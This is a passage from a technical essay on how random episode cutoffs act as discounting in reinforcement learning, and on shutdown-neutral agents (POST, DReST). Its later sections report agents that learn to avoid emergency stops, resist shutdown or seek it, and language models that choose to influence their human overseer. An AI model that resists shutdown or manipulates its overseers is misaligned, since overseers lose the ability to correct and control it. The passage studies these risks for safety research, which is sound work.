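Suppose that half of all episodes have a hazard of 0.5 and the other half a hazard of 0.01, and that the agent knows this but not which kind of episode it is in. Its chance of surviving the next step is (0.5 + 0.99)/2 = 0.745. If it does survive, the episode is more likely to be one of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, after n survived steps the odds of the dangerous hazard against the safe one are 0.5ⁿ to 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of surviving one more step is

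$$\frac{0.5^{\,n+1} + 0.99^{\,n+1}}{0.5^{\,n} + 0.99^{\,n}}.$$

The table shows this agent at successive points in an episode. The last two columns show how much it should value a prize of 5 one step later and a prize of 7 eight steps later, if it gets the offer at that point.

| Steps survived | Chance that the hazard is 0.5 | Chance of surviving the next step | Value of 5 after one step | Value of 7 after eight steps |
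|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 3.73 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.826 | 4.13 | 4.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.890 | 4.45 | 5.15 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.974 | 4.87 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 4.95 | 6.45 |

At the start, the agent should take the smaller prize, but after surviving just one step, it should wait for the larger one. The chance of surviving the next step keeps rising towards 0.99. The agent's goal never changes, and nobody tells it anything about the cutoff.

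A policy without memory can't make this switch if the offer looks the same at every step. Which prize it chooses depends on how it learned. Suppose it estimated the chance of a cutoff from all the steps of all its training episodes pooled together. Dangerous episodes last 2 steps on average and safe ones 100, so 98% of the pooled steps come from safe episodes, and the estimated hazard is only about 0.02. This policy would always wait for the larger prize, even on the first step, where the real chance of a cutoff is 0.255. A policy that instead used the starting odds at every step would always take the smaller prize, even after surviving 50 steps.

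The hyperbolic agent in Fedus and colleagues' work has the second of these problems, as Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out. Its values and policy don't depend on how long the episode has lasted. They derive the optimal policy for an agent that does take elapsed time into account. For a gamma prior with parameters α₀ and β₀, the expected hazard rate after surviving for a time t is

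$$\frac{\alpha_0}{\beta_0 + t},$$

so it falls steadily for as long as the agent survives. The agent doesn't need a detailed memory, because the elapsed time contains all the evidence there is about the hazard.

Schultheis and colleagues computed this policy for a simulated saver who can either spend income for an immediate reward or bank it and earn interest later. The saver spends at first, when the hazard could well be high, and switches to investing after surviving for a while. In a second task, the agent first moves to a small reward nearby, stays there for some time, then leaves for a larger one further away. With geometric discounting, neither policy changed over time.

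Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, make a similar correction to the method of combining many discount factors. They object that the original version has an objective that "resets at every time step". As the episode runs, their version multiplies the weight on each discount factor γ by γ^t and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with each discount factor standing for one possible hazard. The corrected agent did better on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also did considerably better than an agent that was given the elapsed time but still had the resetting objective. The result shows that the resetting objective hurts performance, but it doesn't test whether agents infer a hazard, because these games don't draw a hidden hazard for each episode.

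Survival can also make an agent less patient. When the trainer draws episode lengths from 1 to 20, every step brings the latest possible cutoff closer. Halevy describes people as subject to both effects. Their risk of death rises with age, but the longer they live, the more evidence they have that they are robust. Patience grows with survival only if the second effect is stronger.

If the hazard varies between episodes, unannounced random cutoffs can therefore make an agent's short-sightedness change within an episode. An agent that keeps track of time may take small rewards early on and plan far ahead later. A language model can keep track of time from the text it has written so far. A trainer who wants the same degree of short-sightedness at every step should use one constant hazard in all episodes.

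## What does the learning algorithm teach at the cutoff?

Random cutoffs are equivalent to discounting only if the learning algorithm counts no reward after the cutoff. Many algorithms learn after every step by bootstrapping, which means using the agent's own estimate of future value in place of rewards it hasn't yet observed. At a cutoff, such an algorithm can either count the remaining reward as zero, in which case the agent learns discounted values, or use its estimate, which removes the implicit discount.

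### One step, two possible targets

Temporal-difference learning, the standard bootstrapping method, keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. When the agent collects a reward r and moves from state s to state s′, the algorithm nudges V(s) towards a target:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big].$$

The target is r + γV(s′), which combines one observed reward with an estimate of later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far the current estimate moves toward the target. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 48 moves to 48.25 when the target is 50.5.

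The target for the last step of an episode depends on whether the ending is labeled a termination or a truncation. It is the reward r alone for a termination, but still r + γV(s′) for a truncation, because more reward was available after the cutoff. If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the estimated value of the next state, V(s′), is 50, the target is 1 under termination and 50.5 under truncation.

Now take the agent that receives 1 coin per step and faces a cutoff with probability 0.1 after each. Every step looks the same to it, so it has a single value V to learn. Under the termination label, one target in ten is 1 and the rest are 1 + 0.99V. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

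$$V = 0.9\,(1 + 0.99V) + 0.1 \times 1 = 1 + 0.891V,$$

which gives V ≈ 9.2. Under the truncation label, every target is 1 + 0.99V, so V = 100. The agent learns this value even though its episodes last ten steps on average and only about one in 34,000 reaches 100 steps.

With γ = 1, labeling the cutoff as termination gives V = 10, which matches the equivalence theorem. Labeling it as truncation gives V = 1 + V, which has no solution, so the estimate keeps rising throughout training. Random cutoffs therefore act as discounting only if the trainer labels them as termination.

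The label can also change what the agent does. In the earlier choice between a prize of 5 after one step and a prize of 10 after eight, with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the prizes are worth 4.46 and 3.97 under the termination label, so the agent takes the smaller prize. Under the truncation label they are worth 4.95 and 9.23, so it waits for the larger one. It then reaches that prize in only 43% of its attempts and collects 4.30 coins on average, compared with 4.50 if it had taken the smaller prize.

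An algorithm that only adds up observed rewards, as is common in language-model training, has no estimate of the rewards after the cutoff. It counts them as zero unless the trainer adds an estimate.

### Deadlines the agent can and can't see

Much of what we know about these labels comes from Pardo and colleagues, who studied fixed time limits. They distinguish tasks that end at the limit from tasks that could continue past it but are cut off for convenience in training.

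If the task really ends at the cutoff, a value of zero afterwards is correct, and the agent should observe how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues call such an agent time-aware. Their simplest example is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 on every later step. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the first step yields 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping on the last yields 1. A time-aware agent learns to wait for nine steps and then jump. An agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping.

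When the cutoff is random and unannounced, the agent can't wait for the last step to jump. If the hazard is p, the agent expects (1 − p)/p more steps after a jump, so with γ = 1 the jump is worth 1 − (1 − p)/p. This is −8 at p = 0.1 and positive only when p is above one half, so at p = 0.6 an agent under the termination label should jump immediately. Under the truncation label with γ = 0.99, the jump is worth −98 at any hazard, because the target includes penalties as if the agent stayed in the trap forever.

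Implicit discounting depends on the agent not knowing when the episode will end. If the trainer drew a random length at the start of each episode and showed the agent the remaining time, the cutoff would still be random, but the agent would no longer need to discount for it. It would wait for the prize of 10 whenever at least eight steps remained, and take the prize of 5 otherwise.

Pardo and colleagues' second example is a grid with a goal that gives a reward of 50 in one corner and a goal that gives 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and episodes end after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. They trained three agents with a discount factor of 0.99, using Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value for each action in each state.

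The standard agent treated the time limit as termination and couldn't observe the time. From any square not next to a goal, a third of its moves were the last of an episode, so its target left out the next square's value a third of the time. The hidden deadline therefore acted like a one-in-three chance of termination at each step, which reduced the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66. Even so, squares too far away to reach a goal within a three-step episode still gained some value from it. By the paper's formula, heading for the goal with a reward of 50 was worth 49 from one step away, 31.3 from two, 19.7 from three and 12.0 from four.

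| Agent | Target at the time limit | Worth of heading for the 50 goal from four steps away | Policy it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Last reward alone, time hidden | 12.0 | Go to the nearest goal, even without enough time |
| Time-aware | Last reward alone, time visible | Below 0 | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Bootstrapping at the limit | Last reward plus estimated value, time hidden | 44.6 | Always go to the 50 goal |

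The standard agent's policy suits neither task. It wastes moves if the episode really ends after three steps, and it settles for the smaller goal if the time limit is only a training device.

The same problem appears with neural networks. Pardo and colleagues included the remaining time in the input to agents trained with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks. These time-aware agents did significantly better and learned more stably than standard agents, which often got drastically worse during training at γ = 1. In a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned that the remaining value falls as the deadline approaches, while the standard agent learned a constant average.

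Agents that observe the time limit also learn to exploit it. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With a visible limit of 300 steps, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gains some distance, and the episode ends before the fall can reduce the agent's reward. A hidden random cutoff with a small hazard couldn't teach this dive, because the episode would usually have continued and the fall would lose the robot later reward.

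### Learning to continue past the limit

For tasks that should continue, Pardo and colleagues recommend partial-episode bootstrapping, which adds the estimated value of the next state when a time limit stops the run. This is the truncation target. In the grid, training with it produced the agent that always heads for the 50 goal, although many of its training episodes stopped long before it could get there.

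The agent can learn the values along the whole route without any single episode covering it, because value estimates spread backwards from the goal one step at a time. The agent learns what the squares next to the goal are worth from episodes that start there, and episodes that start further away build on those estimates.

In Hopper, an agent trained with this method on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target at most, while test episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

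Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found similar gains in *Learning to Locomote*, using a different algorithm and physics simulator. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the time limit more often than the others. HalfCheetah's episodes end only at the time limit, so labeling that limit as a true termination wrongly sets the value of future rewards to zero at the end of every episode.

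The method depends on the quality of the estimate. If every episode starts in the same place and stops after the same number of steps, the agent may have no experience of what lies beyond the limit, so the filled-in value is a guess. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting states. Random cutoffs also help, because a few episodes run much longer than the rest and let the agent observe real rewards from later steps.

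The wrong label also interferes with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. The states that a time limit interrupts depend on the agent's policy, so stored endings go out of date as the policy changes. On a grid task where larger stores of experience had badly slowed learning, Pardo and colleagues found that bootstrapping at the time limit made the size of the store almost irrelevant. A constant random hazard avoids part of this problem because it interrupts every state with the same probability under any policy.

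### Which label does a random cutoff get?

Gymnasium reports termination and truncation as separate signals, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, didn't clearly separate. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is termination, the agent can cross the line on a path that would lead to a crash moments later. If it is truncation, the agent has to drive as though the race would continue, which is somewhat slower but keeps the car on the track.

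*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field. It warns that treating a truncated step as terminated corrupts the value updates around every time limit. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast code for assigning credit to actions, also distinguishes the two cases. Both labels stop rewards from one episode leaking into the next, but only truncation adds a value for the state where the run stopped.

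This advice is sound for a task that should continue, but it works against a trainer who wants implicit discounting. Gymnasium reserves termination for endings that depend on the state the agent has reached. A random cutoff doesn't depend on the state, so a programmer who follows the convention will probably label it truncation. The agent will then learn values discounted only by the explicit γ, if at all. To get the implicit discount, the trainer has to break the convention and label the cutoff termination.

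The two labels are also the ends of a continuous range. In *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, White (2016) gives each transition between states its own discount factor instead of using one γ everywhere. The factor might be 0.99 for an ordinary step, and it is 0 for a step that ends an episode. White also allows "soft termination", with a small factor above 0, so a little of the later value still counts.

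White tested this on a simulated taxi that had to pick up and deliver a passenger, with extra costs for turning. The pickup was a subgoal, and the discount factor there set how much weight the agent gave to what followed. With a factor of 0, the taxi took the lowest-cost route to the passenger but was left facing the wrong way for the rest of the trip. With a factor of 0.1, it approached from a better direction, which reduced the total cost from 8 to 7.7.

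In the coin-per-step example, multiplying the value after each random cutoff by 0.1 instead of 0 would raise the learned value from 9.2 to about 10.1, and multiplying it by 0.5 would raise the learned value to about 16.9. Most of the implicit discount therefore remains when a small fraction of the value carries across the cutoff.

A trainer can also apply the discount without cutting episodes short. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulation continues when the agent breaks a safety constraint, but the algorithm multiplies γ by a continuation factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the violation gets worse. The agent learns as if the violation might have ended the episode, while the run keeps supplying data. Because this hypothetical risk of termination depends on the agent's actions, it also gives the agent a reason to avoid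 violations, which a constant risk would not.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how strongly the label can affect a policy when the agent influences the cutoff. The researchers trained a simulated moon lander, which started with a policy copied from demonstrations, under a supervisor who could press an emergency stop. In one test they set the penalty for a stop to zero, so the lander had nothing new to learn and should have kept its policy. But when the code labelled each stop as termination, the lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The label had in effect penalised every stop by removing the value of everything after it. The researchers therefore use truncation in their method, so that the only penalty for a stop is the one they choose.

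### Random stopping as a measuring tool

In the examples so far, random cutoffs change the objective the agent learns to pursue in an endless task. A trainer who has already chosen a discounted objective can also use random cutoffs to measure it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. For a discounted objective J, the exact direction of improvement is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi_t\, Q_\gamma(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

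Here ψ_t is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the action at step t more likely, and Q_γ(s_t, a_t) is the expected discounted return after taking that action. The discount factor γ appears twice. It gives less weight to rewards that arrive long after the action, through Q_γ, and to actions taken late in the run, through the outer γ^t.

A finite rollout, or simulated run, of fixed length can't estimate this exactly, because it leaves out every reward after its last step. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, remove the bias by making the length random. Their method works in three steps:

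1. Run the policy and stop with probability 1 − γ at each step. Keep only the last state and action. Step t is the last with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so this choice reproduces the outer weight.
2. Continue from that state and action for a second random time, stopping with probability 1 − √γ at each step. Multiply the reward at delay k by (√γ)^k and add up the results.
3. Multiply that sum by the ψ of the chosen action, divide by 1 − γ, and use the result to update the policy.

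In the second step, the run reaches delay k with probability (√γ)^k, and the reward there is multiplied by (√γ)^k, so its expected weight is γ^k, as the objective requires. An earlier version stopped with probability 1 − γ at each step and added up the rewards without scaling them. Its estimate has the same average but no upper limit. At γ = 0.9 with a reward of 1 per step, the newer estimate never exceeds about 19.5, while the older one grows for as long as the run continues.

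Because the estimate is right on average, the method provably converges to policies where no small change brings a first-order improvement. Getting such an estimate is inefficient, since each update uses two whole runs to learn about a single action. The estimator also doesn't need to distinguish termination from truncation, because it adds up real rewards and the random stops supply the discount.

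### The weight that common code leaves out

Ordinary random cutoffs produce both discounts in the policy-gradient formula. Suppose the trainer sets γ to 1, ends the episode with probability p at each step, and credits each action with all the rewards that follow it before the cutoff. The episode lasts long enough to include an action at step t with probability (1 − p)^t. If it does, it continues long enough to include a reward k steps later with probability (1 − p)^k. The product of these probabilities is exactly the weight the formula gives that reward when its discount factor is γ = 1 − p.

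Common code for discounted tasks discounts later rewards when it evaluates an action, but it drops the outer γ^t and gives every step of a run the same weight. At γ = 0.9, an action at step 50 gets a weight of 1 when it should get 0.005.

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library leave out this weight. Only one of the eight original papers mentioned the omission. Nota and Thomas also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. If it were, changing one parameter would affect a second parameter's update exactly as much as changing the second would affect the first's. In their small counterexample, the two effects differ by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, so they are equal only at γ = 1.

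A second example shows how the common update can learn a bad policy. An agent must use the same policy at every step, and γ is 0. On the first step, action 1 gives +1 and action 2 gives −1. On the second, action 1 gives −2 and leads to a further +100, while action 2 gives +2 and leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best, with a total of 99. But because γ is 0, the common update uses only immediate rewards, and it weighs both steps equally. Action 1 earns 2 more than action 2 on the first step but 4 less on the second, so training drives the policy towards action 2. That policy gets the worst possible first reward, −1, and the worst possible total, −99.

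This mistake can't occur with true random termination. A discount factor of 0 corresponds to a hazard of 1, so every episode would stop after its first reward. The agent would never reach the second step and would learn to choose action 1.

The example depends on different situations sharing one policy, which happens whenever a neural network treats them as similar. It also covers only the basic update. Nota and Thomas caution that the proof doesn't directly apply to complete algorithms such as PPO, because they add other steps.

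In practice, leaving out the weight often helps. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) studied PPO on simulated robots in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, and suggest that late steps help the network learn useful features of the environment, even when they barely affect the objective. At γ = 0.99, the correct weight at step 500 is less than 0.01, so an exact method would make almost no use of the second half of a 1,000-step run. The correct weighting did better on tasks they designed so that the reward changes sign partway through, which makes late steps misleading about early ones.

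Random termination has the same drawback as the exact weight. At p = 0.01, fewer than one episode in a hundred reaches step 500, so the agent learns little about situations that arise only late in a run.

In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain part of why the common shortcut, the unweighted update, works. If the policy has separate parameters for each state, and episodes can start in any state, the unweighted update still converges to the best possible return. Improving the choice in one state never requires a worse choice in another, so changing a state's weight affects only how fast the agent learns there. For more general policies, they show that the gap between the weighted and unweighted updates shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

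In common code, random cutoffs reduce the number of late steps whether they are labeled as termination or truncation. The label affects only how the code values each action. With a cutoff probability of p = 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, step t appears with weight 0.9^t in both cases. Under termination, the code multiplies later rewards by 0.891 for each step of delay, which is close to the weighting of the steps themselves. Under truncation, it multiplies them by 0.99, so the agent learns mostly from the start of each run but judges its actions by their effects over about the next 100 steps.

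Code that averages over steps instead of summing them within each episode introduces another factor, the average episode length. Ribera Borrell and colleagues note that omitting this factor changes the effective learning rate during training if the policy affects how long episodes last. When every step has the same probability p of ending the episode, the average length is always 1/p, so omitting it only rescales the learning rate by a constant. Setting γ to 1 and labelling every cutoff as termination then gives the same direction of improvement as the exact discounted formula.

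## Would the agent pay to postpone the cutoff?

Random cutoffs match discounting only if the agent can't influence the hazard. Suppose an agent receives 1 coin per step under a hazard of 0.1 and can pay once to halve the hazard for the rest of the episode. Halving the hazard raises the expected total from 10 coins to 20, so an agent that maximizes total reward would pay up to 10 coins.

An impatient agent with γ = 0.9 and no cutoff also values the stream at 10 coins. The two agents would make the same choices under a fixed hazard, but the impatient one gains nothing by paying for a postponement, because no payment changes how much it discounts. Offering to postpone the cutoff for a payment could therefore help show which goal a policy has learned.

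### What training teaches about buying time

If the agent gets this offer during training, what it learns depends on whether the cutoff is labeled a termination or a truncation. With γ = 0.99, the stream under the termination label is worth 9.2 coins at a hazard of 0.1 and 16.8 at 0.05, so the agent learns to pay up to 7.6 coins for the lower hazard. Under the truncation label, the stream is worth 100 coins at either hazard, so the agent learns not to pay. The simulated moon lander that learned to avoid its emergency stop was trained with the termination label.

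Truncation resembles utility indifference, a proposal for stopping AI systems from resisting shutdown. The designer adds a correcting term to the agent's goal so that the agent always expects to do equally well whether it shuts down or carries on. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no reason to keep itself able to shut down safely. An agent trained with truncation similarly acts as if the cutoff won't happen. It gives up nothing to avoid the cutoff, but it also starts long projects that the cutoff will probably interrupt.

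The agent often has no chance to postpone the cutoff during training, because a random number generator it can't influence ends the episodes. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes postponement. What the agent does when it first gets the chance depends on what it has come to value.

### Why the zero point of reward matters

If an episode ends with the same probability p at every step, adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's expected total by c/p, so the agent's choices don't change. If some policies have longer episodes than others, a positive c adds more to their totals.

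Suppose an agent can take a risky job that pays 3 coins per step with a hazard of 0.5, or a safe job that pays 1 coin per step with a hazard of 0.1. The risky job is worth 3/0.5 = 6 coins and the safe job is worth 1/0.1 = 10, so the agent takes the safe job. If the trainer subtracts 1 coin from every reward, the risky job is worth 2/0.5 = 4 coins and the safe job is worth 0, so the agent switches. An impatient agent that faced no hazard would take the higher-paying job in both cases.

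With rewards of −1 per step, the agent's total is higher if the episode ends sooner. At a hazard of 0.1 its expected total is −10, and halving the hazard would lower it to −20. If the episode ended right after the first step, the total would be −1, so the agent would pay up to 9 coins to end it then.

The turning point is zero because the agent gets zero reward after the cutoff. If there is no other discounting, a trainer can't move the turning point by adding a fixed penalty at the cutoff. Every episode ends exactly once, so the agent gets the same penalty whether the episode ends early or late.

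### Death in universal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved similar results for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent that can learn any computable environment, but no computer could run it exactly. In its model of the world, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions.

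They first show that this kind of death is equivalent to falling into Mansour's black hole, then consider an agent that knows its true environment. When rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has positive value. When rewards run from −1 to 0, death is the best possible outcome, and if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

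AIXI has to infer its risk of death from experience, but it can only experience survival. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe one that otherwise produces the same observations. Each time the agent survives a risky step, its belief shifts towards the safe environment. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, falls to zero whatever the true risk.

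For example, an agent that initially considers hazards of 0.1 and 0 equally likely will estimate the hazard at about 0.0005 after surviving 50 steps, even if the true hazard is 0.1. A training algorithm avoids this error because it also learns from the episodes that ended, which an agent relying only on its memory of the current run can't do.

The growing confidence covers only risks the agent has taken. An agent that never steps off a cliff gets no evidence about what would happen if it did. So Martin and colleagues' agent can become sure that it will live forever while still believing that a different action could kill it.

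They suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. A system built to seek its own end would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of going on to make itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a risk. Thornley and colleagues add that an agent that wants to shut down might misbehave on purpose so that people switch it off, or do serious harm to prevent anyone from switching it back on.

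### Patience has a price

An agent that is safe to switch off should neither resist shutdown nor seek it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that this is hard to combine with patience. He writes a run as a list of how much the agent achieves at each step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means 6 at the first step, 2 at the second and shutdown at the third.

A patient agent will give up some amount e now for a large enough gain later, and it will turn down an extra e now if the later loss is large enough. Call the gain ke and the loss le. Starting from a run that pays i now and j later, and writing ≻ for "prefers", the agent's choices are

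$$\langle i-e,\; j+ke\rangle \succ \langle i,\; j\rangle \succ \langle i+e,\; j-le\rangle.$$

Now compare the middle run with ⟨i, shutdown⟩, in which the agent gets i and then shuts down. Thornley assumes that the agent can rank any two runs, possibly as equal, and that its rankings are consistent with one another. There are then two possibilities, which overlap if the runs are equal:

- If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutdown, it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. It will give up e now to prevent shutdown.
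- If it likes shutdown at least as much as continuing, it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. It will forgo e now to bring shutdown about.

A more patient agent accepts a smaller k or l, so it will sacrifice more now for the same later gain or to avoid the same later loss. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. If it is indifferent between shutting down after the first step and carrying on for one more step that yields nothing, it will give up those 50 facts to prevent shutdown and discover 101 instead. The theorem shows that some trades of this kind are acceptable to any agent with even a little patience, not that the agent will resist every shutdown.

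Thornley discusses training agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for later results. He calls the approach promising, but notes that any level of patience makes the agent less useful or less willing to shut down. The approach works only if interfering with shutdown always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

Unlike a random cutoff alone, a discount factor caps that price. The table shows the most that an agent receiving 1 coin per step would pay to reduce a hazard of 0.1. All three agents know the hazard and expect no coins after the cutoff.

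| Hazard after payment | No discounting (γ = 1) | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 41.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 81.8 | 4.6 |
| 0 | No limit | 90.8 | 4.7 |

At a hazard of 0.1, the undiscounted agent looks short-sighted because its effective horizon is ten steps. But that horizon comes entirely from the hazard, so the horizon gets longer as the agent makes itself safer. The agent with γ = 0.9 never looks more than about ten steps ahead, however safe it is. A trainer who uses random cutoffs to keep an agent short-sighted therefore gets this fixed limit only if the agent learns to discount future reward. If it instead learns to maximize total reward up to the cutoff, it has a strong reason to postpone the cutoff as soon as it can.

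### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's proof assumes the agent can rank any two runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that can't rank every pair. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths.

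Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. In his ice cream example, someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always pick mint with chips over plain mint. No single score per flavour can represent these choices, because pistachio's score would have to equal the scores of both kinds of mint, which must differ.

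In the real world an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, and can usually only change the odds. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the person spinning it. A POST agent should therefore never give anything up to shift probability between run lengths, a property he calls neutrality.

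Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10% chance of running for another step and making 2 more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of making 2 at the next step. Resisting makes more paperclips on average, 1.8 compared with 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run lasts one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it lasts two, so the neutral agent allows shutdown.

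A neutral agent behaves as if nothing it did could affect its chance of shutdown, even when that isn't true.

Neutral agents can still invest. Thornley considers a choice between 1 coin now and 3 at the next step, the same payoffs as in the coin world. Neutrality alone doesn't determine the choice, because taking the coin is better in a one-step run and investing is better in a two-step run. With some further assumptions, he shows that the agent adds up its payoffs across run lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Taking the coin then scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

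With these equal weights, the agent would invest even if its chance of reaching the second step were only 10%, in which case investing would yield 0.3 coins on average. Training can set different weights for different lengths, so the trainer could build in typical odds of survival. But unlike an agent that responds to the hazard, this agent wouldn't adjust those weights when the odds changed.

### Paying less for familiar lengths

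To train POST agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward rule called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment and can't remember how long the earlier ones lasted. In episode i of the series, collecting a coin of value c earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here N is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward is smaller for lengths the agent has chosen often.

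With two lengths and λ = 0.9, suppose the agent picked the long run in its first two episodes. In the third, the factor is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it chose, so it has to randomize. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule picks each length equally often and collects as much as possible for whichever length it picks.

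They tested the rule in a small gridworld where each episode lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short episode or one worth 3 in a long episode. They scored neutrality by how evenly the agent split its choices between the two lengths, from 0 for always picking the same length to 1 for an even split. They scored usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness.

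In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the test to neural networks in gridworlds not used in training, and to a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The language model chose between written descriptions of actions, with larger coin values in the test than in training.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
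|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

DReST made the networks more useful in unfamiliar gridworlds, possibly because random choices reduced overfitting. The networks became useful about as quickly as ordinary agents, but the language model took much longer to reach its maximum usefulness.

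These results show that agents can learn to randomize between run lengths and do the same on similar tasks. It is less clear whether this makes them neutral about shutdown. Cullen and colleagues gave language models 100 prompts with an option to influence a human overseer, which would bring a higher expected reward but reduce oversight. The DReST model took this option much less often than the ordinary model (47% of the time, compared with 91%), but a neutral agent should never have chosen to influence the overseer, since the other option was better for any given run length. A rate of 47% is about what we would expect from a model that had simply learned to pick at random.

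### Objections to POST

Thornley addresses the worry that POST agents will randomly resist shutdown. He replies that in real choices, each option could lead to a run of any length, and neutrality determines which option the agent takes. The 47% result suggests that whether random choice leads to neutrality needs direct testing. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this in environments that involve chance.

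The reward rule also does not specify when the agent randomizes. An agent could pick a run length at random at the start of an episode, plan around it, and resist any interference, including shutdown, that would upset the plan. Its run lengths would still look neutral. To detect this, a trainer would have to check whether the choice was still random when the agent reached the button.

In some cases, neutrality doesn't rule out resistance. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because the site is convenient. Thornley suggests having several ways of shutting the agent down, since it is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also reason that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful and can expect to make 10 paperclips at the next step instead of 2. Resisting would then be better if the run is long. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would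 be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, that effort raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%.

Another objection is that agents with gaps in their preferences make bad trades, such as paying for something they could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also rejects John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that such agents follow strategies that are certain to be worse than an available alternative.

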